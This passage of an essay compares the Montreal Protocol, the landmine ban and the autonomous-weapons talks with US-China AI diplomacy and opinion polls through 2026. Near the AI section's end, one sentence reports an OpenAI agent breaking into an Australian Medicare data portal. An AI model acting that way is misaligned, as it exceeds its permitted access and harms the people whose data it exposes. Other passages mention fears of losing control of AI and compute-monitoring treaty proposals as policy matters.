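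Even so, members have kept extending the treaty. By July 2026, 173 of them had ratified the Kigali Amendment on HFCs, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. In November 2025, members suspended a country's trading rights under the treaty for the first time, barring North Korea from trade in one group of chemicals. The treaty has lasted through the end of the Cold War, China's rise and nearly four decades of changing governments, though it has never conflicted with any country's vital security interests.

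### Britain, France and the environmental movement

Values may have changed well before 1987. Some 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in 1970, and the government set up the EPA that year. In polls by the *New York Times* and CBS, the share who thought environmental standards could not be too high, whatever the cost, rose from 45% in 1981 to about two thirds in 1986. Concern about air, rivers, pesticides and wildlife had grown together, as one would expect if values had changed, not just opinion on one issue. This is better evidence for the values-first side than there is for any earlier agreement in this series.

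The movement also led to legislation. In 1977 Congress told the EPA to act on threats to the ozone layer, which gave environmentalists grounds for the lawsuit that worried American producers. Without the movement, the United States might have had no rule on aerosols in 1978 and no reason to lead the negotiations.

Britain and France show the limits of this explanation. Western Europeans also told pollsters that protecting the environment was urgent, but the British and French governments resisted cuts for longer than the American one. Their chemical companies, ICI and Atochem, exported much of what they made, and some European officials suspected that the American campaign was a way to help DuPont. Each side wanted a rule that would mainly burden the other. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity, which its firms could easily accept because they had capacity to spare.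 The United States and its partners proposed a ban on aerosols, which they had mostly introduced already.

Britain signed the protocol in 1987, before British consumers had protested much about CFCs, so public pressure came too late to explain why it signed. British aerosol makers agreed to give up CFCs only in 1988, after a campaign by Friends of the Earth, and Margaret Thatcher took up the cause that year. By then the science was firmer and ICI was developing substitutes. Public pressure may well have helped Britain to accept the stricter limits of 1990.

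Orszag and Dinan (2008) observe in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Britain, which had been reluctant to act on ozone, later actively supported limits on greenhouse gases, while the United States went from supporting action on ozone to resisting those limits. It seems unlikely that within a decade the British came to care more about the planet and the Americans less. The cost of each agreement to each country explains the switch better, though not completely.

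The environmental movement therefore probably made the Protocol come sooner, as the weak claim about values predicts. The movement may also have been necessary for American leadership. But governments in China, India and the Soviet Union, which faced no environmental movement of comparable strength, accepted the same rules. Trade restrictions and the fund gave China and India reasons to do so that did not depend on their citizens' values.

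## Campaigns to ban landmines and autonomous weapons

The 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines has no inspectors to enforce it and, unlike the Montreal Protocol, no trade penalty for countries that stay outside. Campaigners won it in about five years, mainly by making one weapon shameful to own, and no member left for a quarter of a century. But in 2025, five European states near Russia gave notice that they were leaving. A similar campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval, began in 2013 and has not yet produced a treaty.

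### How norms spread

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a successful norm into three stages. In the first, people they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. They usually work through an organisation, and they have to describe the problem in a way that makes others care about it. If they win over enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point, which Finnemore and Sikkink think seldom happens before about a third of the world's states have accepted it. It also matters which states accept it, because some norms achieve little without certain countries. In the landmine campaign, persuading a government that made the weapons was more important than persuading one that had never owned any.

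In the second stage, the cascade, other states follow quickly because they want to be respectable members of international society. They often join without any pressure from their own citizens. In the third stage, which many norms never reach, officials, lawyers and soldiers take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

A simple rule captures the part that peer pressure plays. Suppose a state joins a ban, and stays in it, if

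e × s + v ≥ c

where s is the share of states already inside, e is the standing a state would lose by being the only one outside, v is how strongly its own leaders or voters reject the weapon, and c is the military cost of giving it up. Let e be 10 and v be 0. A state with a cost of 3 joins once 30% of states have done so. Its joining raises s, which brings in states with slightly higher costs. A state with a cost of 12 never joins, however many others do.

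Now suppose that 84% of states have joined and a new threat increases one member's military loss under the ban from 3 to 9. Its standing is worth only 8.4, so it leaves, though it would have stayed if v had been 2. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a norm can spread widely through peer pressure and still be fragile wherever the military need for the weapon increases.

### From six organisations to a treaty

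Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. They included Human Rights Watch, a foundation of American Vietnam veterans, and charities that cleared mines or treated the injured. An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close, so it cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, and it can remain dangerous for decades after a war. The founders had seen the results where they worked. The campaign's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) recounts that they held conferences around the world and trained local partners to lobby their own governments.

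Governments first negotiated over landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. In May 1996 they agreed to restrict landmines but not to ban them. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government that wanted a complete ban to return to Ottawa and sign one by the end of 1997. The talks that followed were open to any state, and no state had a veto.

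By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported a ban, and Finnemore and Sikkink place the tipping point there. They suggest that Britain and France, both mine producers, helped start the cascade of support by backing the ban by mid-1997. Negotiators adopted the treaty on 18 September, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa on 3 December. The United States had asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes, and refused to sign without them. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also did not join.

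Five years is a very short time for a population to change its lasting priorities, and this change was narrow as well as fast. The governments that gave up antipersonnel mines kept their artillery and even their anti-vehicle mines. A public that now cared much more about foreign civilians would presumably have wanted limits on other weapons that kill them. A ban on cluster munitions followed only in 2008, and MAG, a mine-clearance charity that helped found the landmine campaign, says the landmine treaty inspired it. This suggests that diplomats and activists were repeating a method that had worked, rather than responding to a general change in public values.

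The campaign to ban landmines appealed to values people already had, since almost everyone already believed that children should not be maimed on their way to school. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that norms against bodily harm to innocent people are especially effective when the link between the cause and the injury is short and obvious. Ordinary people helped by signing petitions, and Princess Diana's walk through an Angolan minefield in January 1997 put the subject on front pages. But the people who changed their position were mostly ministers and diplomats, who came to see a standard army weapon as disgraceful.

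### What the treaty changed

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty must stop using, making and trading antipersonnel mines at once, destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. By late 2025, 94 members had destroyed more than 55 million mines. Some of these mines were probably old and unwanted, so the total exaggerates the treaty's effect. Finland and Poland provide the best evidence that the treaty had an effect. According to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), Finland finished destroying a million mines in 2015 and Poland more than a million in 2016. Both have since indicated that they may start making mines again, so they probably would not have destroyed their stocks without the treaty.

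About 50 countries made antipersonnel mines before the ban. In 2025 the campaign listed 12 that might still make them, of which only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively producing or developing them.

Few governments still lay these mines. Between mid-2024 and October 2025, the campaign found that Russia was using them extensively in Ukraine, as was the army in Myanmar, and it found reports that Iran and North Korea were laying them along their borders. None of the four belongs to the treaty. There were also growing signs that Ukraine, a member, was using them. Armed groups, which cannot join, laid mines in 13 countries. Most of the 31 states then outside the treaty seem to have laid none, though many were not at war and had no reason to.

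American policy suggests that the stigma has only limited influence on a major power outside the treaty. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in October 1992, the same month the campaign began, so the later norm cannot explain that decision. In June 2022 the Biden administration promised not to help anyone else use them outside the Korean peninsula, but in November 2024 it announced that it was sending some to Ukraine.

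Casualty figures are harder to interpret. The Red Cross's mid-1990s estimate that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month was little more than an informed guess. The campaign's count, which also includes casualties from other explosives left over from wars, had fallen below 4,000 a year by 2013. *Landmines* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) reports that it has since risen, to 6,279 in 2024 and at least 6,929 in 2025, the highest total since 2020.

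Much of the recent harm is in countries that never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, together about half the world total. Syria accounts for most of the increase over 2024, because people returned to mined land after the Assad government fell. A treaty between states can also do little about mines improvised by armed groups, which caused 2,077 casualties in 2024. Factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 that year, about a quarter of the total but triple the 2020 figure.

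Mine clearance has meanwhile continued. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that 163 square kilometres were cleared and 115,000 antipersonnel mines destroyed in 2025.

### Five members leave

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said military threats to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that they wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister announced similar plans on 1 April. Latvia's parliament was the first to vote for withdrawal, in mid-April, according to Counter-IED Report's *Campaigners sound alarm as European nations move to exit landmine ban*.

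| | Baltic states | Finland | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave notice | 27 June 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| Left the treaty | 27 December 2025 | 10 January 2026 | 20 February 2026 |

A state that withdraws from the treaty must wait six months, and if it is at war when the six months end, it must stay until the war is over. Ukraine therefore could not leave. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the treaty does not allow either. The rule against leaving in wartime may have hastened other countries' withdrawals, because a country that fears an invasion must leave while it is still at peace. Finland's prime minister said that his country faced no immediate military threat and that leaving would help it prepare for changes in its security.

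Military commanders had not been asking for the mines. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces opposed withdrawing from the Mine Ban Treaty. He said that other weapons could do the job as well or better, that mines were not effective against mechanised infantry, and that guarding minefields around the clock would take many people. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that his country could defend itself without leaving the treaty. The Finnish Defence Forces had written in 2022 that they did not regard the mines as a critical capability.

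The commanders may have changed their minds as the war in Ukraine continued and American protection seemed less certain. But if their earlier advice was still sound, the five governments abandoned the norm for a small military gain, perhaps partly to send a signal to Russia and to their own voters.

Those voters' views are harder to establish. The parliaments approved the withdrawals by large margins, 157 to 18 in Finland and 107 to none in Lithuania, although Human Rights Watch calls the process "formal, but rushed". In November 2024 a group of Finnish lawmakers and former officials had launched a citizens' initiative for leaving. More than 80,000 people across Europe signed a petition asking the five countries to stay, but a petition open to a whole continent is weak evidence of what Finns or Poles think. Politicians rarely vote so heavily against something they believe their voters value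 highly, so the public in these countries probably favoured leaving or was not much concerned.

Until then, all five governments had seemed to firmly support the norm. They voted every year for the UN resolution promoting the treaty and condemned Russia for laying mines in Ukraine. Yet within months they were openly weighing the advantages of a weapon they had called unacceptable, so the norm was not a taboo for them. All five had also joined the treaty fairly late, between 2003 and 2012, when membership was already normal for a European democracy. This is consistent with the idea that states which join for the sake of their standing will leave when membership becomes a greater military disadvantage.

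Norway also borders Russia, but it helped lead the original campaign for the treaty and has stayed in. It was among at least 22 members that expressed deep concern about the withdrawals. Its border with Russia is short and in the far north, so it may simply have less need of mines. But if conviction makes a norm more durable, we would expect early leaders like Norway to stay longest.

By November 2026 no other member had left, Lebanon had joined, and 162 states remained bound. The treaty changed what many governments did for 25 years without a broad change in public values beforehand, which counts against the strong claim. It then lost members where the threat was greatest, which gives some support to the claim that durable governance needs deeper values. But it is not obvious which values would have kept the five in the treaty. Mines on Finnish soil would mostly endanger Finns, so greater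 concern for foreigners would hardly have been enough to keep Finland in. Finns would also have had to accept a greater risk of losing a war to avoid injuries to civilians after it.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Activists launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, and several of its founders had worked on the landmine ban. Governments began formal discussions the next year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that had failed to ban landmines in 1996. The convention now has 128 members and still works by consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to begin negotiating an agreement by 2026.

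They came close to doing so in Geneva that November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a set of rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, and the majority gave ground on the final text through Friday night to win over Russia and the United States.

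According to Løvold of Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" were cut from the draft text on autonomous weapons between about 2:00 and 3:30 on Saturday morning. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, and left open whether it would be binding. Løvold's account is openly partisan, but ABC News also reports that Russia and the United States want fewer limits on developing these weapons, and that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia for obstructing the talks. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that others might view it less favourably.

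### What the public thinks of killer robots

Polls about autonomous weapons in general show wide opposition. In a 28-country survey that Ipsos ran for the campaign in the winter of 2020–21, 61% of respondents opposed using these weapons in war and 21% supported it.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a more detailed survey, conducted in January 2026, of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. This last use had the lowest average rating in all nine countries, but the average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

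The two surveys differ in their countries, dates and questions, so the gap between them does not prove that opposition has declined. An average near the middle can also hide strong feelings on both sides. Part of the gap probably comes from the wording, since Ipsos asked about a class of weapons, while Jungherr and colleagues described a defensive system aimed at enemy units on a battlefield. In surveys on nuclear weapons, people similarly reject the weapon in general but accept it in a particular case.

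Moral objections influence these answers, but only on a narrow range of uses. People who thought machines should never decide over life and death gave the fully autonomous system lower ratings, but rated the six uses taken together about the same as everyone else did. Belief that AI benefits society predicted support for the autonomous system about four times as strongly as this objection predicted lower ratings. Surprisingly, people who worried more about AI's risks were also more willing to see armies use it. They may think it is dangerous to lack a powerful technology that rivals have, though Jungherr and colleagues point out that a single survey cannot confirm this.

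In a survey in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive of military AI. Fear of Russia could weaken opposition to autonomous weapons, much as it led five countries to end their bans on mines. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show that anyone changed their mind.

### Why the campaigns moved at different speeds

Landmine campaigners could have victims appear in person. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who lost both legs to a mine, accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on the campaign's behalf in 1997. Opponents of autonomous weapons have mostly had to warn about future harm. Activists say that drones that can strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, but armies have not deployed them widely, and a bereaved family may never learn whether a person or a program chose the target.

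Visible victims help campaigns win bans, but a ban is possible without them. In 1995 members of the same consensus forum banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies had deployed them widely. The major powers accepted the ban because they expected to lose little.

They expect to lose much more by giving up autonomous weapons. Jungherr and colleagues describe autonomous drones and ground robots as a source of tactical advantage in Ukraine, whereas Latvia's commander could dismiss landmines as a minor addition to other barriers. Autonomy is also likely to become more valuable, so a government that agrees to a ban now cannot know how much it is giving up. In the rule given earlier, c is high for the leading military powers and may be rising, and peer pressure from small states will not outweigh it.

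Autonomy is also harder to define and to check. A deminer can dig up a mine and photograph it, and volunteers have been able to monitor the landmine treaty largely from public information. Autonomy depends on a weapon's software. Two drones with the same hardware may differ only in whether the program waits for a human to approve the strike, and an army could change that with an update. A state would therefore find it difficult to prove that it was obeying a ban, even if it wanted to.

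The choice of forum probably explains most of the difference in speed. The landmine campaign also failed while every government had a veto. It succeeded about 18 months later because Canada took the talks elsewhere. Most countries at the November conference supported work towards a treaty on autonomous weapons, so that campaign passed the one-third mark, the usual measure of a tipping point, some time ago. The public does not seem to be the main obstacle either. The governments in favour could probably finish a treaty of their own fairly quickly.

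Løvold thinks they should now pursue a treaty outside the consensus forum. Such a treaty would not bind the United States or Russia, which are among the leading developers of these weapons, but it might stigmatize the weapons enough to influence countries that never sign. The landmine treaty had some influence of this kind, but it did not stop Russia from laying mines or the United States from supplying them to Ukraine.

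## Artificial intelligence: public concern and government action, 2023–2026

Since 2023, researchers and company heads have warned that the most capable general-purpose AI systems might help someone build a weapon, or that operators might lose control of them. Many Americans now share this worry and tell pollsters they want rules. The US government has resisted binding rules, and in September 2026 it and China agreed only to discuss the risks and to warn each other of serious incidents.

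### What Americans tell pollsters

On 30 September 2026 Quinnipiac University published a national survey of adults, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with these results:

| Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 25% not so concerned or not at all |
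| Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| What AI companies in the United States should do | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AI's effect on day-to-day life | 53% more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |
| The greater worry | 52% people using AI to harm humanity, 33% autonomous AI agents doing so |
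| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some, 74% not much or none |

The wording makes the first result look stronger than it is. Someone can be somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival and hardly ever think about it, so the 38% who are very concerned are a better measure of alarm. The question on safety standards is more demanding because it mentions a drawback, slower development, which most respondents accepted. But it leaves out the risk President Trump stresses, that China might take the lead.

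The question about pace also concerns only American companies, which 77% of Americans want to slow down or stop. In the 1950s, most Americans opposed a unilateral halt to nuclear tests. If they think about AI the same way, fewer would support a slowdown at home once they heard that Chinese companies would carry on, and a treaty binding both countries might be more popular.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were hopeful about scientific advances but worried about jobs, and pessimistic on balance.

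People can hold such views without giving them much weight. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Half said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last of 13 issues they cared about. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician known for his fights with the AI industry. The low ranking is more credible because such an organisation is unlikely to have wanted it. Americans in 1945 gave control of the atomic bomb a similarly low priority.

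### Opinion in other countries

Most of the world is less worried. In 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup polled, more adults felt positive about AI than negative, as Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. Among adults who had heard of AI, majorities in 25 countries expected it to improve their daily lives, and majorities in 18 expected it to be good for their country as a whole.

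People can like a technology and still want rules for it, just as people who enjoy flying want aircraft inspected. But these results show that alarm about AI has not spread around the world, and an international agreement needs the consent of more than one government.

The other government that matters most is China's. In a 2024 Ipsos survey cited in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was probably more urban and better educated than the population, and people in China may be cautious about criticising something their government promotes. Even so, the 44-point gap is too large for sampling alone to explain.

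### New values or opinions about AI

American concern about AI rose quickly and then levelled off. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 52% in August 2023, and was 50% in 2025. In Quinnipiac polls, the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good also hardly changed between March and September 2026, despite many developments in AI.

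People's lasting priorities seldom shift by 14 points in eight months. These polls give no sign that Americans' answers on other subjects also moved, as we would expect if their values had changed. People say they worry about their jobs, their safety and the companies in charge. As with fallout, people can become alarmed about a new danger without changing their values.

The 86% of Americans who now rank safety above progress give defenders of the values-first view only weak evidence that priorities have changed. Few of these people had ever cared how fast AI developed, so they gave up little by saying it should develop more slowly. Their answer would be better evidence if the question had asked them to accept higher prices or a Chinese lead in AI.

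### AI in the 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reported that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring safety did well. The industry had done better earlier in the year, when Bores, one of its main targets, failed to win a seat in Congress.

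AI did decide votes when it was the subject of the ballot measure. CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, most of them intended to restrict construction, and Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that the industry lost almost all of them. It won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents talked about utility bills, water and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

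These votes show that Americans will act against the AI industry when a project threatens their own town. They are weak evidence that Americans fear for human survival. Their effect on AI development may also be small, because a company that loses in one county can build in another, as CFC makers could until the Montreal Protocol.

A simple sum shows how a policy with 86% support can still be worth nothing to a candidate. Let s be the share of voters who support safety standards and o the share who oppose them. Let p and q be the shares of each group who would change their vote over the issue. A candidate who backs the standards gains

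s × p − o × q

Suppose 1% of supporters would change their vote over the issue, but 10% of opponents would, because more of them work or invest in the industry. With 86% support and 9% opposition, the candidate gains 0.86 points and loses 0.90. If 3% of supporters cared enough to switch, the candidate would be ahead by about 1.7 points, which can decide a close race. These switching rates are invented, and campaign money would also matter. But the example shows that a small rise in how much supporters care can help the candidate more than winning over the remaining opponents.

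### From Bletchley Park to Shenzhen

Governments began holding summits on AI safety in 2023, but the four held through February 2026 produced no binding rules. At the first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. The organisers of the next meeting, in Paris in February 2025, called it an "action" summit instead of a safety summit, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its statement. India hosted an "impact" summit in February 2026.

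Americans' concern about AI barely changed in Pew's surveys between the first and third of these summits, while their government went from signing a declaration about catastrophic harm to warning against excessive regulation. A presidential election explains the government's shift better than public opinion about AI does.

The European Union is the main exception to the lack of binding rules. Its AI Act of 2024 puts legal duties on companies that sell AI in any of its 27 member countries. But these countries already had a common parliament and courts, and the United States and China share no such institutions.

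Under President Biden, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi took up AI again when they met in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese academic commentary (Fudan University, 2026) credits that meeting with helping to bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. The American specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure how much the new channels for consultation would achieve.

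In September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The American text is nearly identical but uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November the governments still had not said who would staff the channel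 or what would follow an alert.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI development. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

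Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The second statement is much weaker, because it leaves out minor operations and nobody has defined "major". Human involvement could also be nominal, as when one person approves a hundred targets in a minute.

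Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. China's account of the meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The same week, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons.

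Nothing the two governments have announced is yet known to have changed which systems either country builds or how it uses them. In Keohane's terms, this is closer to harmony than to cooperation, since each side would want a warning about a runaway system even if it did not intend to change its own plans. It may still lead to further agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty less than two months later.

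### What came before the September agreement

The order of events in 2026 rules out some explanations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13–15 May | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing |
| 17 July | China gathers partners at an AI conference in Shanghai, and Xi calls for shared rules |
| 21 July | Reuters reports that the two governments plan to hold talks on AI |
| 12–13 September | Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, calls for a slowdown |
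| 16–18 September | Semafor and CBS publish their polls |
| By 24 September | Officials hold a first AI dialogue during trade talks |
| 25–26 September | The governments announce the dialogue and the incident channel |
| 30 September | Quinnipiac publishes its poll |

Asia Times (2026) dates the Reuters report to July, so the plan for talks predates both Amodei's essay and the September polls. The essay and the polls at most made the subject more urgent. Americans' general concern about AI was older still, but it had been high for about three years without producing an agreement, so it does not explain why one came in September 2026. Support for a test ban had also been high before 1963 without producing a treaty.

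Incidents and experts' warnings probably had more influence on the agenda. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), though the Australian government did not learn of it until September. By then prominent people in technology and politics had been calling for stricter regulation for weeks. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the summit's agenda. One would also expect governments worried about accidents to want a channel for reporting incidents.

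Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times claim that Washington asked for the talks because it feared falling behind, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at the Shanghai conference. They have an obvious motive for saying so, and Trump says the opposite, that America is ahead. Either account would explain the timing, because a government has more to gain from talking to a rival whose systems have become good enough to be dangerous.

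Trade also mattered. The two sides held their first AI dialogue within their regular economic talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September results came alongside a trade truce and work on military crisis communications. Leaders who wanted a successful summit could add an AI channel while giving up almost nothing.

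In each of these explanations, a few officials made the decision, and they seem to have been thinking about accidents, the other country and the next summit. Public opinion may have made it easier for Trump to agree to something, but it did not persuade him to accept rules. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

### Proposals for binding limits

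Campaigners and some company heads want much stronger measures than a hotline. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories did. In October 2025 the same group published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and there was "strong public buy-in". Public consent would therefore be needed to lift the ban as well as to impose it, which is an unusual role for the public.

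In his September 2026 essay, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development but also continued limits on China's access to advanced chips. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes his view that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". China's foreign ministry condemned the essay as fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called it a Cold War playbook. To Beijing, the proposal looked like an offer to cooperate only if China stayed behind. Soviet officials had a similar complaint about the Baruch Plan.

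The most detailed proposals rely on controlling computing power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computation anyone could use to train a model, and would check compliance by tracking AI chips and verifying how they were used. The institute concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

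Chips are a sensible thing to control because only a few companies can make the best ones, and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. But the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, and the two uses look the same from outside. To distinguish them, the parties to a training limit would need inspectors in each other's data centres or monitoring devices on the chips. The limit would then be one of the more intrusive agreements governments have considered, closer to the control of uranium plants than to the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. It would also become less reliable if developers learned to build dangerous systems with less computation.

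The potential gain from leading on AI also makes agreement harder. Trump has repeatedly declared that the country that leads on AI "wins". If he is right, a country could gain enormously by cheating on an agreement, and caring somewhat more about foreigners helps least in disputes of this kind. Agreement would be much easier if leaders came to believe that whoever wins the race may lose control of what it builds. Cheating would then offer little gain, and even purely selfish governments would have a reason to agree on limits. Evidence about how AI systems behave might therefore matter more here than a change in values.

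For now, both governments act as if leading in AI matters a great deal. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant, George Chen, who thinks the two sides may build trust by starting with easier matters such as farm trade, an approach Mitrany would have supported.

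### What the lack of binding rules means

One reading of these three years is that public opinion alone does not determine government policy. Nearly nine in ten Americans want independent safety standards, but their government opposes international rules. China's people seem to be among the world's most enthusiastic about AI, yet their president calls for shared rules and technical standards. If opinion drove policy, one would expect the two governments' positions to be reversed. China may have more to gain from rules because it has fewer advanced chips, much as the Soviet Union wanted to ban nuclear weapons before it had any. China also risks little by calling for rules while the United States refuses them.

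The other reading is that the concern is real but too weak to move a government. On this view, politicians have done little about AI because voters, who put it last of 13 issues, have asked for little. People express concern about human survival when a pollster raises the subject, but their ranking of issues is a better guide to what they would make sacrifices for. The data-centre votes fit this reading well, because people who felt directly harmed got their way.

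The second reading is more convincing for the United States, but it supports the values-first view less than it may seem to. A disaster can make an issue feel close and move it up voters' lists without changing their lasting priorities, as when fear of fallout rose and fell. The values-first view depends on the stronger claim that Americans will not insist on binding limits until they care more about foreigners or future generations. Concern about a danger to Americans themselves offers little support for that claim. The argument also risks being circular, since anyone can explain the lack of a treaty by saying that the public did not care enough. That explanation is informative only if someone says beforehand how much concern would be enough.

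WilmerHale expects AI to top the next Congress's agenda when Democrats take control in January 2027. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it. A domestic law would show that concerned voters can bind American companies, but it would not bind Chinese companies. Nor can an American election settle whether Beijing would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

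## How fast public values and opinions change

If states will accept intrusive limits on a dangerous technology only after their citizens come to care more about foreigners or future generations, the limits may arrive too late. The sceptical argument runs as follows:

1. Broad public values change over decades.
2. Dangerous technologies can arrive within years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima.
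3. A strategy that waits for new values before seeking rules will therefore produce the rules too late.

Holt doubted that voters could change quickly enough. Persson and Savulescu propose moral enhancement as a faster route than education. Langer wanted reformers to change institutions without waiting for public values to change.

Critics dispute different parts of the argument. Some social scientists argue that values don't always change slowly, because a determined minority or a great shock can speed up the change. Campaigners for a pause in AI development say the technology doesn't have to arrive so soon, since people decide how fast to build it. A defender of the durability claim can accept that values change slowly and technology arrives fast, but argue that states could agree on rules now and need new values only later, to make the rules last.

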